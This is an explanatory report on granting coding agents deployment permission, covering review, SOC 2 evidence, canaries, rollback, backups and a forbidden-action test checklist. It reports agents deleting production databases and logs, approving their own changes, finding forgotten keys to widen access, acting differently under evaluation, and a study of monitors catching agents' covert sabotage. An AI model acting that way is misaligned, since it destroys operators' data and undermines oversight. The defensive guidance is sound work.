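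Buçinca and colleagues tested interfaces that interrupt that habit by making people think before accepting an AI's answer, for example by asking them to give their own answer first. The 199 participants accepted fewer wrong answers, but they gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure made pathologists' mistakes from trusting AI more severe, though not more frequent. This research mostly predates agents that work for hours and change many files, and little of it concerns software review, so the size of any effect on pull requests is unknown.

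For code review, Jarmak recommends giving reviewers evidence that could prove the change wrong and asking them questions they can't answer by ticking a box. A reviewer of the checkout repair might have to name a customer who should not be able to see an order, and point to the test that confirms that customer can't see it. The reviewer can still get this wrong, but has to look at the part of the change that matters.

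Teams also have to decide whether to review every change. Grazier does, and he forbids his agents from proposing that he review only a sample or let some changes through on tests alone. To keep the reviews manageable, he limits each change to under 1,500 hand-written lines and works on one branch at a time. He accepts that his reading speed limits how fast Whelk can grow.

An experiment by Kale and colleagues, which Jarmak also cites, supports having people review selected cases instead. People caught about 15% more covert misbehaviour by AI agents when automated monitors chose which cases they saw than when they had to oversee everything, with false alarms held at 1%. The figure may not apply to ordinary bugs in pull requests, because the experiment measured hidden sabotage in a test environment. But the experiment does show that reviewing every change can catch fewer problems if it leaves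 too little time for the dangerous ones.

### What SOC 2 requires

Companies that sell software to other businesses often have to show an auditor how they approve changes. One common audit is SOC 2, in which an independent accountant reports on how a company protects its systems and its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets out the standards in *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023).

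According to Cyberday's *CC8.1*, criterion CC8.1 requires a company to authorise, design, document, test, approve and implement changes to its software, data and infrastructure in a way that meets its objectives. The criterion's "points of focus" describe what good controls usually include. The one on approval, in Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes*, requires that "a process is in place to approve system changes prior to implementation". It doesn't require a person to give the approval.

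Companies have some freedom in how they meet the criterion. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), an earlier edition, says that applying the criteria takes judgement and that the points of focus are there to help management. The accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) says a company need not address every point to satisfy a criterion.

Automated approval could therefore meet CC8.1 in principle, but the requirement for independence is harder to meet. *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, a summary of the 2022 revision written by Wolf & Company, another accounting firm, stresses that no one should be able to approve or test their own work. A fixed rule that people wrote and only people can change can reasonably be considered independent of the agent whose work it checks, but an agent that approves its own pull request cannot. An auditor would have to judge whether two sessions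 of the same model running under one person's account are separate enough.

Bashi AI's main problem is that its evidence could mislead an auditor. The company chose approval by someone other than the author as its proof of control. An auditor who looked up one of the 71 merges would find the technical lead's approval and probably assume he had made the decision. By the end of the study, 43 of those merges had reached production, where Manji expects an auditor to sample.

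He plans to disclose the agent-submitted approvals in the description of the company's controls, and he proposes keeping a record that a person with authority took responsibility for each decision. Among the merges that went through while enforcement was off, he expects an auditor to distinguish those approved afterwards under the recorded emergency procedure from those nobody approved. No auditor has yet assessed Bashi AI's evidence, so he is predicting what one would accept.

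## Limiting and undoing damage after a deployment

Even careful reviewers approve some faulty changes, and an agent with deployment permission may have no reviewer at all. A team can reduce the blast radius, which is the amount of damage one bad action can do, by releasing each new version to a few customers first and making it easy to roll back. Engineers developed most of these methods long before coding agents existed. They work well for faults that appear quickly and have no lasting effects, but much less well for changes that delete data or charge a card.

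### Canary releases

Google's *Canarying Releases* explains that engineers judge a canary by comparing it with the old version, which most customers still use. Suppose the online shop takes 20 orders a second and the agent's checkout repair makes 20% of them fail. In half an hour, about 7,200 orders would fail if every customer got the new version at once, compared with about 360 if only 5% of customers got it.

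Monitoring has to measure the new and old versions separately. A 20% error rate in 5% of the traffic raises the overall rate by only one percentage point, which can look like ordinary noise. A good version can also look bad if a team judges a 30-minute canary by the errors of the past hour, because that hour may include an unrelated fault from before the release.

The canary also needs enough varied traffic to trigger the fault. A canary run at four in the morning, when a shop is quiet, is unlikely to reveal a problem that occurs only under heavy load. AWS wrote in 2020 that its pipelines wait for a minimum number of requests as well as a minimum time. They deploy first to a single machine or similar unit, which handles at most 10% of a region's requests, then to a low-traffic region, a high-traffic one and finally larger groups of regions. A typical change takes four or five business days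 to reach every region.

Some faults affect the old version as well as the canary. The migration that locks the orders table, for example, would stop orders on both, so comparing them would show no difference. Google therefore advises teams to also check the service against fixed targets.

The navigation app Waze estimated that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that affect users (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). That estimate predates today's coding agents.

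### How long a canary has to run

Suppose the old version fails on 0.1% of orders and the new one on 0.2%. A common rule of thumb gives the number of requests each version must receive before a team can expect to detect the difference:

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the average of the two error rates and d is the difference between them. The 16 comes from conventionally choosing a 5% significance level, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the versions are equally good, and 80% power, which detects a real difference of size d 80% of the time. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 16.

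For the shop, p is 0.0015 and d is 0.001:

n = 16 × 0.0015 × 0.9985 / 0.001² ≈ 24,000

A 5% canary at this shop gets one order a second, so it takes almost seven hours to collect enough orders. Comparing it with all the traffic on the old version, instead of an equal-sized sample, cuts this to about three and a half hours. A 30-minute canary gets only 1,800 orders, which by the same formula is enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 0.1% to about 0.7%. The formula is rough here, though, because the old version would produce only two errors in that many orders.

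Canaries are less useful to small companies because they get fewer orders. A shop with one order a minute would send only three orders an hour to a 5% canary, so it would take 11 months to reach 24,000 orders. The shop would learn more from testing with simulated customers.

Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* treats the canary as a check for severe faults, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, and leaves subtler comparisons to later stages with more users. That is a sensible use of a short canary, but passing it doesn't show that the new version is as reliable as the old one.

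When agents produce changes faster than a team can canary them, each release has to include more changes. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries confuse the results. If each canary takes seven hours, a team can finish three a day. A codebase with 74 merges a day, like Honeycomb's at its peak, would then need about 25 changes in each release. If a release fails, engineers have to work out which of the 25 changes caused it, and a rollback removes the good changes along with the bad one.

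### Feature flags

A feature flag is a switch in the code. When the flag is on, the shop runs the new checkout, and when it is off, the old one. The team can deploy the new checkout with the flag off, then turn it on for staff, for 1% of customers and eventually for everyone. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, suggests assigning customers to groups by ID number, so that each customer consistently gets the same version.

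If the new checkout fails, the team can turn it off with its feature flag, without rolling back the deployment, as AWS points out. But the flag controls only the code behind it. If the agent also upgraded a library that the old and new checkouts share, the upgrade stays in place when the flag is turned off. The required checks should therefore test the shop with the flag both on and off.

Old flags also accumulate. Ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations, and arc42's *Feature Toggles* warns that nobody can test them all. Hodgson recommends removing most release flags within a week or two. The newsletter manager.dev cites the $460 million loss at the trading firm Knight Capital as a warning about badly managed flags, though it notes flags were not the only cause.

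An agent that can change feature flags can release unfinished code to every customer without deploying anything, so a team should treat permission to change flags as a form of deployment permission.

### Automatic rollback

At AWS, nobody watches most deployments. The pipeline monitors an alarm that goes off when measures such as the error rate or response time cross a threshold. When it goes off, the pipeline restores the previous package, often before the engineer on call has responded. The alarm also covers the team's other services, because a change to one can break another. While an alarm is active, the pipeline blocks new deployments, but developers can override the block to release a fix.

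An alarm misses a fault that doesn't affect what it measures. If the checkout wrongly counts the delivery charge towards the £100 needed for a discount, customers pay the wrong price without any error message. A missing permission check is even harder for an alarm to detect. The shop shows a customer someone else's order instead of refusing the request, so the error rate may fall.

Sometimes the alarm works, but the old version can't work with what the new one left behind. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of a new version that starts compressing the data it saves, which the old version can't read after a rollback. Even changing one number can cause trouble. If servers expect a signal from each other every five seconds and a new version sends it every ten, the old servers treat the new ones as failed during the release and close their connections.

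AWS tests for this by deploying a change to half the servers in a realistic test environment, then to the rest, and then rolling it back in the same stages. The test environment needs several servers, because with only one the old and new versions never run side by side.

A person may also have to finish the recovery after a rollback, so AWS doesn't deploy automatically at night or on weekends, and many of its teams also exclude Fridays. An agent can deploy at three in the morning, when the engineer who would have to repair any damage is probably asleep. It makes sense to allow only rollbacks and urgent repairs at that hour, since routine changes can wait.

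### Deployment limits and time to object

A pipeline can limit how many deployments it accepts in an hour, and a central limit like this works regardless of why the automation went wrong. Schulman and Perot (2018) describe a central service, introduced at Google in 2009, that applies sanity checks and rate limits to automated work such as upgrading machines and shutting down racks. They credit it with preventing many outages.

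The pipeline might accept four deployments an hour from coding agents and stop after two rollbacks in a row. Abdelwahab observes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going, sometimes making things worse as it tries to repair the damage. Limits give somebody time to intervene. The hourly limit should count deployments by all the team's agents together, or several sessions could each use the full allowance, and it should not count rollbacks. Neither limit prevents a single disastrous action, like the request that deleted PocketOS's volume.

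Another option is to announce a change and deploy it after a delay unless somebody objects. Meta delays some changes this way before merging them into its main code. This takes less of people's time than requiring approval, but silence can mean that everyone agreed or that nobody looked. For example, a four-hour delay that begins at 11 p.m. on a Friday gives most teams no real chance to object.

Reading 100 notices a day at five minutes each would take more than eight hours, so delaying deployment to allow objections is more useful for a few serious changes, such as deletions. The team should also test that an objection stops the deployment.

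### What can be undone

A rollback restores the program, but it can't reverse everything the program did. Changes differ greatly in what remains afterwards.

| Change | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless code, which saves nothing between requests | Restore the previous version | Requests that failed in the meantime |
| Configuration | Restore the recorded settings | Effects on other systems that used the wrong ones |
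| Additive database change, such as a new column | Return to the old code and leave the column unused | New data that the old code ignores |
| Deletion | Cancel it during a delay, or restore a backup | Loss of anything newer than the backup |
| Leaked secret | Replace the secret | Whatever somebody copied or changed with it |
| Message sent | Send a correction | The original, which people may have acted on |
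| Payment made | Refund it | Bank charges, complaints and lost trust |

The risk of a change depends on what it does, not its size. A one-line edit to stateless code can send an email to every customer. A canary limits how many customers get the email but can't unsend it. If a shop has 200,000 customers, a 5% canary of a faulty mailing still sends 10,000 wrong emails. Google's method for calculating the harm from a canary also leaves out incidents such as data leaks, where the harm isn't proportional to the number of failed requests.

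Teams can make some of these actions easier to undo by delaying them. Abdelwahab advises teams to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". If the shop holds outgoing emails in a queue for ten minutes, an engineer who spots the mistake within that time can cancel them.

### Changing a database in reversible steps

Engineers call the gradual method of renaming a database column expand-and-contract. As Liquibase's *What is Expand-Contract Pattern?* explains, it replaces one risky change with several deployments that are each safe by themselves. To rename `email` to `customer_email` in the orders table, the agent would make six:

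1. **Add the new column.** It must allow empty values, so that the old code can keep saving orders without filling it in. The team can return to the old code at any time.
2. **Write to both columns, but read the old one.** Hodgson (2023) calls this a dual write. A rollback is still safe, but orders saved after it will have nothing in the new column.
3. **Copy the old values across.** The team does this in small batches to avoid overloading the database, then checks that the columns match. If a rollback interrupted the dual writes, it has to copy the missing values again.
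4. **Read the new column, but keep writing to both.** If this fails, the team can go back to the version from step 2, because the old column is still up to date.
5. **Stop writing to the old column.** From now on, any version that reads the old column will miss new orders.
6. **Delete the old column.** The team can recover it only from a backup, and any version that uses it will fail.

Each deployment has to finish before the next begins. At AWS, engineers check that every server has the new version, because a server that missed the update may be unable to read the new data. They also usually wait a few days before writing in a new format. They can undo either the preparation or the switch on its own, but not both, because the original version can't read anything written since the switch.

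A team using this method might let the agent deploy the first four steps on its own, with automatic checks, and have a person decide when to stop maintaining the old column and when to delete it. The agent could still lock the table while adding a column or copying data, so its database commands need limits on how long they can wait or run.

### Backups an agent cannot destroy

Two measures describe how well a team can recover lost data. The recovery point is the latest moment to which it can restore the data. The recovery time is how long it takes to get the service working again. A shop with a daily backup could lose up to 24 hours of orders, which at 20 a second is about 1.7 million. Keeping a continuous log of database changes can reduce the loss to minutes. A live copy of the database doesn't protect against accidental deletion, because it copies the deletion too.

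Old backups matter when nobody notices the damage right away. Railway's *Backups* lists daily backups kept for six days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89. If an agent's change corrupts customers' addresses for three weeks, every daily backup will contain bad addresses. An older weekly backup may have the correct addresses, but restoring the whole backup would discard three weeks of orders. Engineers would have to recover just the addresses and merge them with the newer data.

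**Separate credentials.** An agent that can delete the database should not be able to delete the database's backups. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends that the backup service refuse destructive requests from all of a customer's accounts, including those that machines use. The customer would have to authorise an exceptional deletion through a separate channel. The guidance concerns criminals who destroy backups to extort money, but the same protection works against an agent with too much access.

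**Separate storage.** PocketOS lost its ordinary backups because they were in the volume that the agent deleted. A contributor to the Railway forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* warns that deleting a project removes both the database and any backups stored in that project. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Immutable backups* (2026) describes cloud storage that prevents any person or process from changing or deleting a backup.

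**Delayed deletion.** Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well as volumes. According to the NCSC, a delay protects data only if an alert will reach the owner even when the owner's systems are compromised. The delay also has to cover the action that destroys the data. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer asks for help after a database command destroyed an active business's bookings and financial records. According to the reply, Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a volume but not a command run inside the database. An agent with the database password can therefore destroy all the data in it without triggering the 48-hour delay.

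**Testing restores.** The University of Washington course slides *Data Integrity* call backups "useless" because "What people care about is restores." Alexey Grigorev had never fully tested a restore before Claude Code deleted his course database, which AWS took 24 hours to recover. He now tests one every night, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. A script builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, then counts the rows in one table. He keeps the copy ready to replace the live database.

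This test shows that the backup works and how long recovery would realistically take. But counting rows wouldn't reveal wrong values in them. At the shop, a better test would also check a few known orders and the time of the newest one. Grigorev has also turned on deletion protection, though he notes that somebody can still turn it off from the command line. He now runs destructive commands himself.

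### When fast rollback can replace review

Automatic deployment was common at large companies before coding agents. Grubic (2023) describes Conveyor, Meta's deployment tool, which can send a change to production as soon as it passes its tests, though someone may still have reviewed the change before it joined the main code. If a team can undo a bad deployment in minutes, having a person read every change before it is deployed may seem wasteful. Brooker (2022) argues that deployment is also an opportunity to fix known flaws, so holding changes back can delay those fixes.

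The argument is convincing for some changes. Suppose one checkout change in 50 makes 20% of orders fail, and a 5% canary detects the fault and rolls it back within ten minutes. About 120 orders fail, and most of those customers can try again. Reviewing all 50 changes for 15 minutes each would take 12.5 hours, and the reviewer might still miss the fault. A shop could reasonably prefer an occasional failed canary to reviewing every change.

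The calculation depends on detecting the fault quickly. According to a post on the engineering blog charity.wtf, moving fast is safe for teams that can usually find problems in new code before their customers do, but most teams lack the monitoring tools to do this.

The argument also depends on the harm being small and temporary. If the same canary lets customers see strangers' addresses, it could expose 600 orders in ten minutes. No alarm would go off, so the release would continue to everyone else. Rolling it back later would stop further exposure, but customers would already have seen the addresses. The argument also fails for deletions, leaked secrets, payments and messages, where the damage may be done before the rollback starts. These changes need a barrier beforehand, which could be a human reviewer, a fixed limit on refunds, or a credential that doesn't permit deletion.

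In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen make a more modest case for relying on canaries. Engineers at CloudKitchens use them for more than 80% of service releases. Dauginis and Chen expect companies to want lighter safeguards as AI writes more code, but they say careful human inspection has so far kept the code's quality from falling.

Reviewers also look for problems that alarms don't detect. A change can run without errors and still duplicate existing code, make the next repair harder or add something the shop's owner never wanted. The team can revert such a change only after somebody notices the problem.

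## What to check before granting the permission

A rollback can't recall a leaked secret or restore deleted orders, so a team needs to review an agent's access before giving it deployment permission. This one-time review assesses how much harm the agent could do with all the access it would have, whether by mistake or on an attacker's instructions. It is broader than a pull request review, which checks whether one change is safe.

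Suppose the online shop deploys 40 times a week, almost always to its web front end, which produces the pages customers see. An engineer approves every change and starts every deployment. The owner wants the coding agent to do this alone.

### Ten questions for the reviewer

The best evidence is what the reviewer has watched happen or read directly from the live settings. Statements from the agent, or from the engineer who set it up, can only help the reviewer decide where to look.

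| Question | Evidence | Finding that stops the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions does the agent need, on which services? | A written list, compared with the live permissions | The live permissions allow something that isn't on the list |
| Which credentials can it reach? | A search of everything the agent and its deployed code can read | A credential whose powers nobody can state |
| What is the worst action they allow? | The most damaging command for each credential, with an estimated cost | A severe, permanent loss that the team could rule out by removing a power |
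| What keeps the agent out of the rest of production? | A refused connection or command | Only a written instruction |
| Do the gates bind the agent? | Refused attempts under the agent's own identity | The agent can get round a gate or switch it off |
| Have people rehearsed a rollback and a restore? | The date, duration and result of the last rehearsal | No recent rehearsal, or a failed one |
| Do the logs identify the agent? | A test action traced to the agent's session | The logs name a person instead, or the agent can edit them |
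| Who answers for its actions? | One named person's written acceptance | Nobody, or someone who can't withdraw the grant |
| Who can stop it, and how fast? | A timed drill | Nobody is available at the hours when it deploys |
| When does the grant expire? | An end date that the system enforces | No end date |

### What the agent needs and what it can reach

Permission to "deploy the front end" is too vague to review. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a team has to limit which tools an agent can see, whether it can use them at the current step, what details it can supply, what data it gets back and what authority it can pass to other agents. The shop could give its agent one deployment command that accepts only the number of a build the pipeline has already made. The agent couldn't supply a server address or a command to run, or give another agent access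 to the deployment command.

Removing a permission can show whether an agent needs it. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this test for rules files, which an attacker can use to make an agent request too much access. It removes one requested permission at a time and runs the same task with and without it. In tests, it detected all 314 attacks and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless cases. The shop could replay last week's deployments in a test environment with and without each permission. The replay should include a failed release, because otherwise the permission to roll back would look unnecessary.

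The agent can reach more than the credentials the team gave it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency NIST, warns that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, and that even an agent with strict limits may find a forgotten one and use it to gain more access. The reviewer should therefore search for keys from inside the agent's own session, because a person's account may have access to different files. The search should include old branches, caches, connected tools and any secrets the pipeline supplies. The reviewer also has to check what each key allows, because its name can be misleading, as it was with Crane's token for managing web domains.

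Reviewers can easily miss the credentials that the agent's code will have once it is live. Some front ends include server code that reads from the database to build each page. An agent that can deploy that code can write a page that uses the server's database password, even if the agent never sees the password.

At the shop, the reviewer finds three problems. The deployment token can also run migrations and delete the orders database. An old settings file contains an administrator's key. The front-end server connects to the database through an account that can change or delete any table.

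### Comparing small faults with a rare disaster

The reviewer next estimates how much harm the worst action would do. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's media and technology regulator, assesses risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, and includes how easily people can reverse an agent's actions as a factor in severity. For the shop, the comparison might look like this, with all figures illustrative.

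| Event | Chance per deployment | Cost | Expected loss per deployment | Expected loss per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault, such as a broken page | 1% | £2,000 | £20 | £800 |
| Loss of customer data | 1 in 100,000 | £5 million | £50 | £2,000 |

The expected loss is the chance of a fault multiplied by its cost. Data loss is a thousand times less likely than an ordinary fault, but it costs the shop more on average. An agent that made half as many ordinary faults would save £10 per deployment. Removing every way the agent could delete data would save up to £50 per deployment, from the first one.

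A longer trial wouldn't achieve this. In three months of supervised deployments, about 520 in all, the shop would expect to see about five ordinary faults, so it would learn something about that risk. The chance of seeing even one data loss would be 1 − 0.99999⁵²⁰, or about 0.5%. If the true risk were ten times higher, the shop would still have a 95% chance of finishing the trial without losing data. The shop would therefore learn almost nothing about the more expensive risk from a clean trial.

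Nobody can know that the chance is exactly 1 in 100,000, but at these figures, data loss costs more on average than ordinary faults as long as its chance is above 1 in 250,000. Even below that, removing the power to delete would be sensible, because deploying a front end doesn't require it and a £5 million loss could close the shop.

The engineer's deployments sometimes fail too, so only the increase in risk counts against the agent. If the engineer spends 15 minutes on each deployment at £60 an hour, the agent saves £15. An added £50 in expected losses from data loss per deployment would outweigh that saving. Without that added risk, the permission would be worth granting on these figures if the agent raised the rate of ordinary faults by less than 0.75 percentage points.

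*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it becomes. A trial's results apply only to the model tested, and an upgrade can change how the agent behaves, as Anthropic found with its incident agent. Withholding the credential works only if the agent can't reach another copy, so the shop also has to delete the old settings file and cancel the administrator's key.

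An agent that can't delete anything could still do serious harm. Front-end scripts run in customers' browsers, where a malicious one could copy card numbers and passwords as customers type them. A script in the site's shared header may also run on the checkout page, so banning the agent from that page wouldn't be enough. The shop therefore decides that a person will approve every script change, on any page.

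### Enforcement, logs and the people in charge

AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, an August 2026 framework of controls for coding agents, recommends a "steering document" of security rules that the agent reads at the start of each session. AWS acknowledges that this makes secure code more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A rule such as "Never touch the orders database" is useful, but the reviewer should also check that the database server refuses the agent's connection.

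The reviewer should also ask when the team last practised a rollback and a restore, and whether the people who would be on call took part. If the shop last restored its database eleven months ago, before it changed hosting providers, it needs to do so again before the agent is allowed to deploy.

Mikhalev's commit log, like Bashi AI's approval records, doesn't show whether an agent or a person acted. In one month, 3,072 commits carried his name, and his agents wrote most of them. To test the shop's logs, the reviewer can have the agent deploy a harmless change, then ask a colleague who wasn't there to work out which agent deployed it, who asked for it and which version of the code it came from.

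The agent must not be able to change those logs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives an imaginary example in which a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

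One named person should be accountable for what the agent does and have the authority to withdraw its permission. IMDA adds that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have. For example, an engineer who isn't allowed to delete the orders database shouldn't be able to authorise an agent to do it.

Stopping an agent can take longer than people expect, so the team should practice it and time the drill. Closing the agent's session doesn't cancel a deployment already in the queue. Some systems accept a revoked short-lived token until it expires, so a 15-minute token may keep working for up to 15 minutes. The drill should confirm that the old credential fails, because it's possible to delete the wrong token, as Cline did. It should also confirm that a rollback still works after the agent loses access.

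The grant needs its own expiry date, which should apply to the role that issues the agent's tokens. Each token may last only minutes, but if the agent can keep requesting new ones, the permission never ends. If nobody renews the shop's grant, the agent goes back to proposing changes.

### Trying the forbidden actions

The team has to try the actions it has forbidden as well as read the settings, because a setting may not do what its name suggests or may not cover every route. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful model. Before each run of its benchmark for coding agents, automated probes try each forbidden operation, then try to get round the restriction, and finally check that permitted work is still possible. If a required probe fails, the researchers discard that sandbox and start with a new one.

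The shop can do the same in a safe copy of its systems:

| Forbidden action | Direct attempt | Other routes to try | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging unapproved code | Merge a change to a checkout script that nobody has approved | Push straight to the production branch, switch off branch protection, or ask another agent to approve or merge | Merging a change to a page's colours after the required checks pass |
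| Editing the pipeline | Remove a test from the deployment workflow | Edit a script the workflow runs, rename the required check, or add a second workflow | Deploying the colour change |
| Deleting a database | Delete the orders database through the hosting provider's API | Drop its tables from a front-end page, run a destructive migration, or delete the backups | Showing products and placing a test order |

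The copy should contain invented customers and have its own credentials. Before deleting anything, the tester has to confirm that nothing in the copy can connect to production. In the July website case, the address for the scratch database turned out to be that of the production database.

The agent's identity in the copy also needs the same permissions as the one it will use in production. If an engineer sets up the two identities by hand, the agent may pass the test with a narrow role and then receive a broad one. Creating both from the same configuration file avoids this, and the reviewer can compare the live settings afterwards.

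A person should run the forbidden commands using the agent's identity. If the tester only asks the agent to delete the database, the agent may decline, which doesn't show whether the server would have rejected the command. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently during evaluations. The test passes if the server rejects the command, the database still exists and the log records the attempt under the agent's name.

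The team can then give the agent an ordinary task that it can't finish without a forbidden action, which may reveal a route the tester didn't think of. Davidovich and colleagues examined 200 restricted runs of one agent on two tasks and found that almost all the extra cost came from building workarounds. The workarounds were legitimate in the benchmark, such as building a tool from source when the agent couldn't download it, but the same persistence could lead an agent to a forgotten credential.

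As Jarmak advises, the tester should also switch off parts of the gate, such as the service that records approvals, and check that deployments stop.

### What restrictions cost

Restrictions can also stop an agent from doing its job. Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 89 tasks. Their strictest policy blocked most internet addresses, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. It made seven tasks impossible. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

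The policy's effect on the success rate was fairly predictable. On tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked under the policy, the rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On solvable tasks that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The shop can therefore run its usual deployment script under the restricted role before involving the agent. If the script works, the restrictions will probably have little effect on the agent's success. If it fails, the team can change the script or add the one missing permission, which is safer than letting the agent look for a workaround.

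These results come from one benchmark with three attempts at each task. Davidovich and colleagues measured how restrictions affected the agents' work, but didn't test whether the restrictions would stop an attacker.

### AWS's framework and government guidance

AWS ranks seven risks by severity, from prompt injection down to scope creep, where an agent asked to fix one fault also changes other code. Some of its controls apply while the agent writes code and others in the pipeline. AWS separates fixed rules, which give the same result every time, from AI reviewers, which can catch problems that no rule covers but may also miss them. It leaves decisions that need judgement to people.

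AWS and the government agencies agree on much of the rest. They recommend giving agents as little access as possible and requiring a person to approve actions that are hard to undo. AWS, NIST and IMDA all warn that people who receive too many approval requests start approving them without thinking. The clearest disagreement is about how much a person has to approve.

| | AWS | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | IMDA | OWASP |
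|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and credentials | A separate, narrow credential for each tool server | A separate identity and keys for each agent | A separate identity, which may be tied to a person or department | Short-lived credentials for the current task |
| What a person approves | Most pull requests and the final release, with possible exceptions for low-risk changes | High-impact actions, with agents used only for low-risk tasks | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | All AI-generated code |

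Under OWASP's rule, a person would have to review every change, so the shop couldn't give any agent the kind of deployment permission it wants to grant. AWS says automated checks alone may be enough for many low-risk changes, and expects more automated approval as tools improve. AWS sells a coding agent and deployment services, so it benefits when companies automate more, but its reasoning about reviewers' attention is sound. If the shop followed AWS's advice to require one approval after the security scans and another before release, 40 deployments a week would need 80 approvals. Reviewers would then be more likely to approve changes reflexively, which AWS warns about.

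The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would let agents do only low-risk, non-sensitive work. Permission to deploy the whole front end would therefore be too broad, because it would cover riskier changes such as a new checkout script as well as low-risk ones such as a new product photo. In a July 2026 follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again called for clear approval points for riskier actions. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that could classify its own changes as low-risk could avoid review.

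AWS's framework leaves out several of the ten questions. It does not cover an expiry date for an agent's permission, a procedure for stopping the agent or a rehearsed restore. It recommends scanning new code for passwords but not searching for old credentials that the agent could find. It does advise against a Kiro setting that approves every tool call automatically and may have contributed to the Cost Explorer outage.

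The five-country guidance covers more of these points. It recommends credentials that expire when a job ends, time limits on authority that one agent passes to another, tested plans for recovering from a compromised agent, and regular checks of whether agents can bypass safeguards. It doesn't explain how to carry out those checks or how quickly somebody should be able to stop an agent. IMDA also recommends a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline, but gives no target time.

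More detailed US guidance is still in preparation. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is a project to adapt the government's standard security controls to AI, which federal agencies have had to call "Super Intelligence" since September 2026. NIST plans separate guidance for single agents and groups of agents, but had published neither by late October. A related NIST project, which gives deploying code to production as its example of what agents may do, is still collecting comments, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It began with a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys.

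There is also no agreed way to compare products that restrict agents, so for now a team choosing one has to run its own tests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes measuring how many attacks such a product prevents, how often it blocks legitimate work, how much it slows the agent and how much effort it requires from users.

### Who should do the review

The engineer who wants the permission knows the system best and should gather the evidence, but somebody else should decide. That person needs enough technical knowledge to run the tests and enough authority to refuse. IMDA suggests that senior managers decide what agents may be used for, product teams test them, and security teams look for weaknesses. A company with four engineers can't divide the work that finely, but it could have an engineer who didn't set up the agent run the tests and the owner accept the remaining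 risk. It might also pay an outside specialist to try the forbidden actions.

An agent can help by searching files for keys or drafting the list of permissions. The reviewer still has to check the results against the live settings, and the agent under review shouldn't decide whether it has passed.

One objection is that the review will become paperwork. The five-country guidance alone lists more than a hundred recommended practices, and a busy engineer can tick every box without testing anything. A slow review can even increase the risk. NIST observes that people already lend agents their own credentials because it is quick and convenient. If approval takes six weeks, more people will do this instead of waiting, and the company will have no record of their agents.

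The objection is a good reason to keep the review short and base it on tests. For the shop, two people could do most of it in a day. At £60 an hour, 16 hours of work costs £960, less than half the illustrative estimate of £2,000 a week for the risk of data loss. The record can mainly list the commands the testers ran, the responses they got and the problems they fixed.

The company can also test the reviewers by giving them a practice set-up in which one token has too many permissions and seeing whether they find it. If they don't, or if ten reviews in a row lead to no changes, the company should look at how its reviewers work.

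Even a careful review covers the system only as it was that day. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a purchasing agent whose permissions a company checks only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker later compromises a minor tool the agent uses and gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. The shop therefore turns its forbidden-action tests into a script and runs it every week and whenever someone changes the pipeline or the agent's model, tools or permissions.

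### The shop's grant

After the review, the shop grants the agent less access than the owner wanted. It replaces the shared deployment token, cancels the old administrator's key and gives the front-end server a database account that can read products but can't change or delete anything. Orders go through a separate service that the agent can't deploy. If 25 of the 40 weekly deployments change only text, images or styles, the agent saves the engineer a little over six hours a week.

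| Term | What the shop grants |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agent may deploy builds of the web front end that the pipeline has made from merged code |
| Changes it may merge and deploy alone | Text, images and styles, after every required check passes |
| Changes a person must approve | Scripts, software packages, and anything on the checkout or login pages |
| Actions the systems must refuse | Deploying other services, running migrations, deleting data or backups, and changing the pipeline, the gates or its own permissions |
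| Limits | Weekdays from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m., at most four deployments an hour, with a canary release each time and a stop after two rollbacks in a row |
| Conditions | The forbidden-action tests pass every week, and the team has restored the database from a backup within the past 30 days |
| Owner | The lead engineer, who answers for the agent's deployments and can withdraw the grant at any time |
| Stopping it | Whoever is on call can block new deployments within one minute and cancel any in the queue |
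| Expiry | After 90 days the agent can only propose changes, unless the owner renews the grant after a new review |

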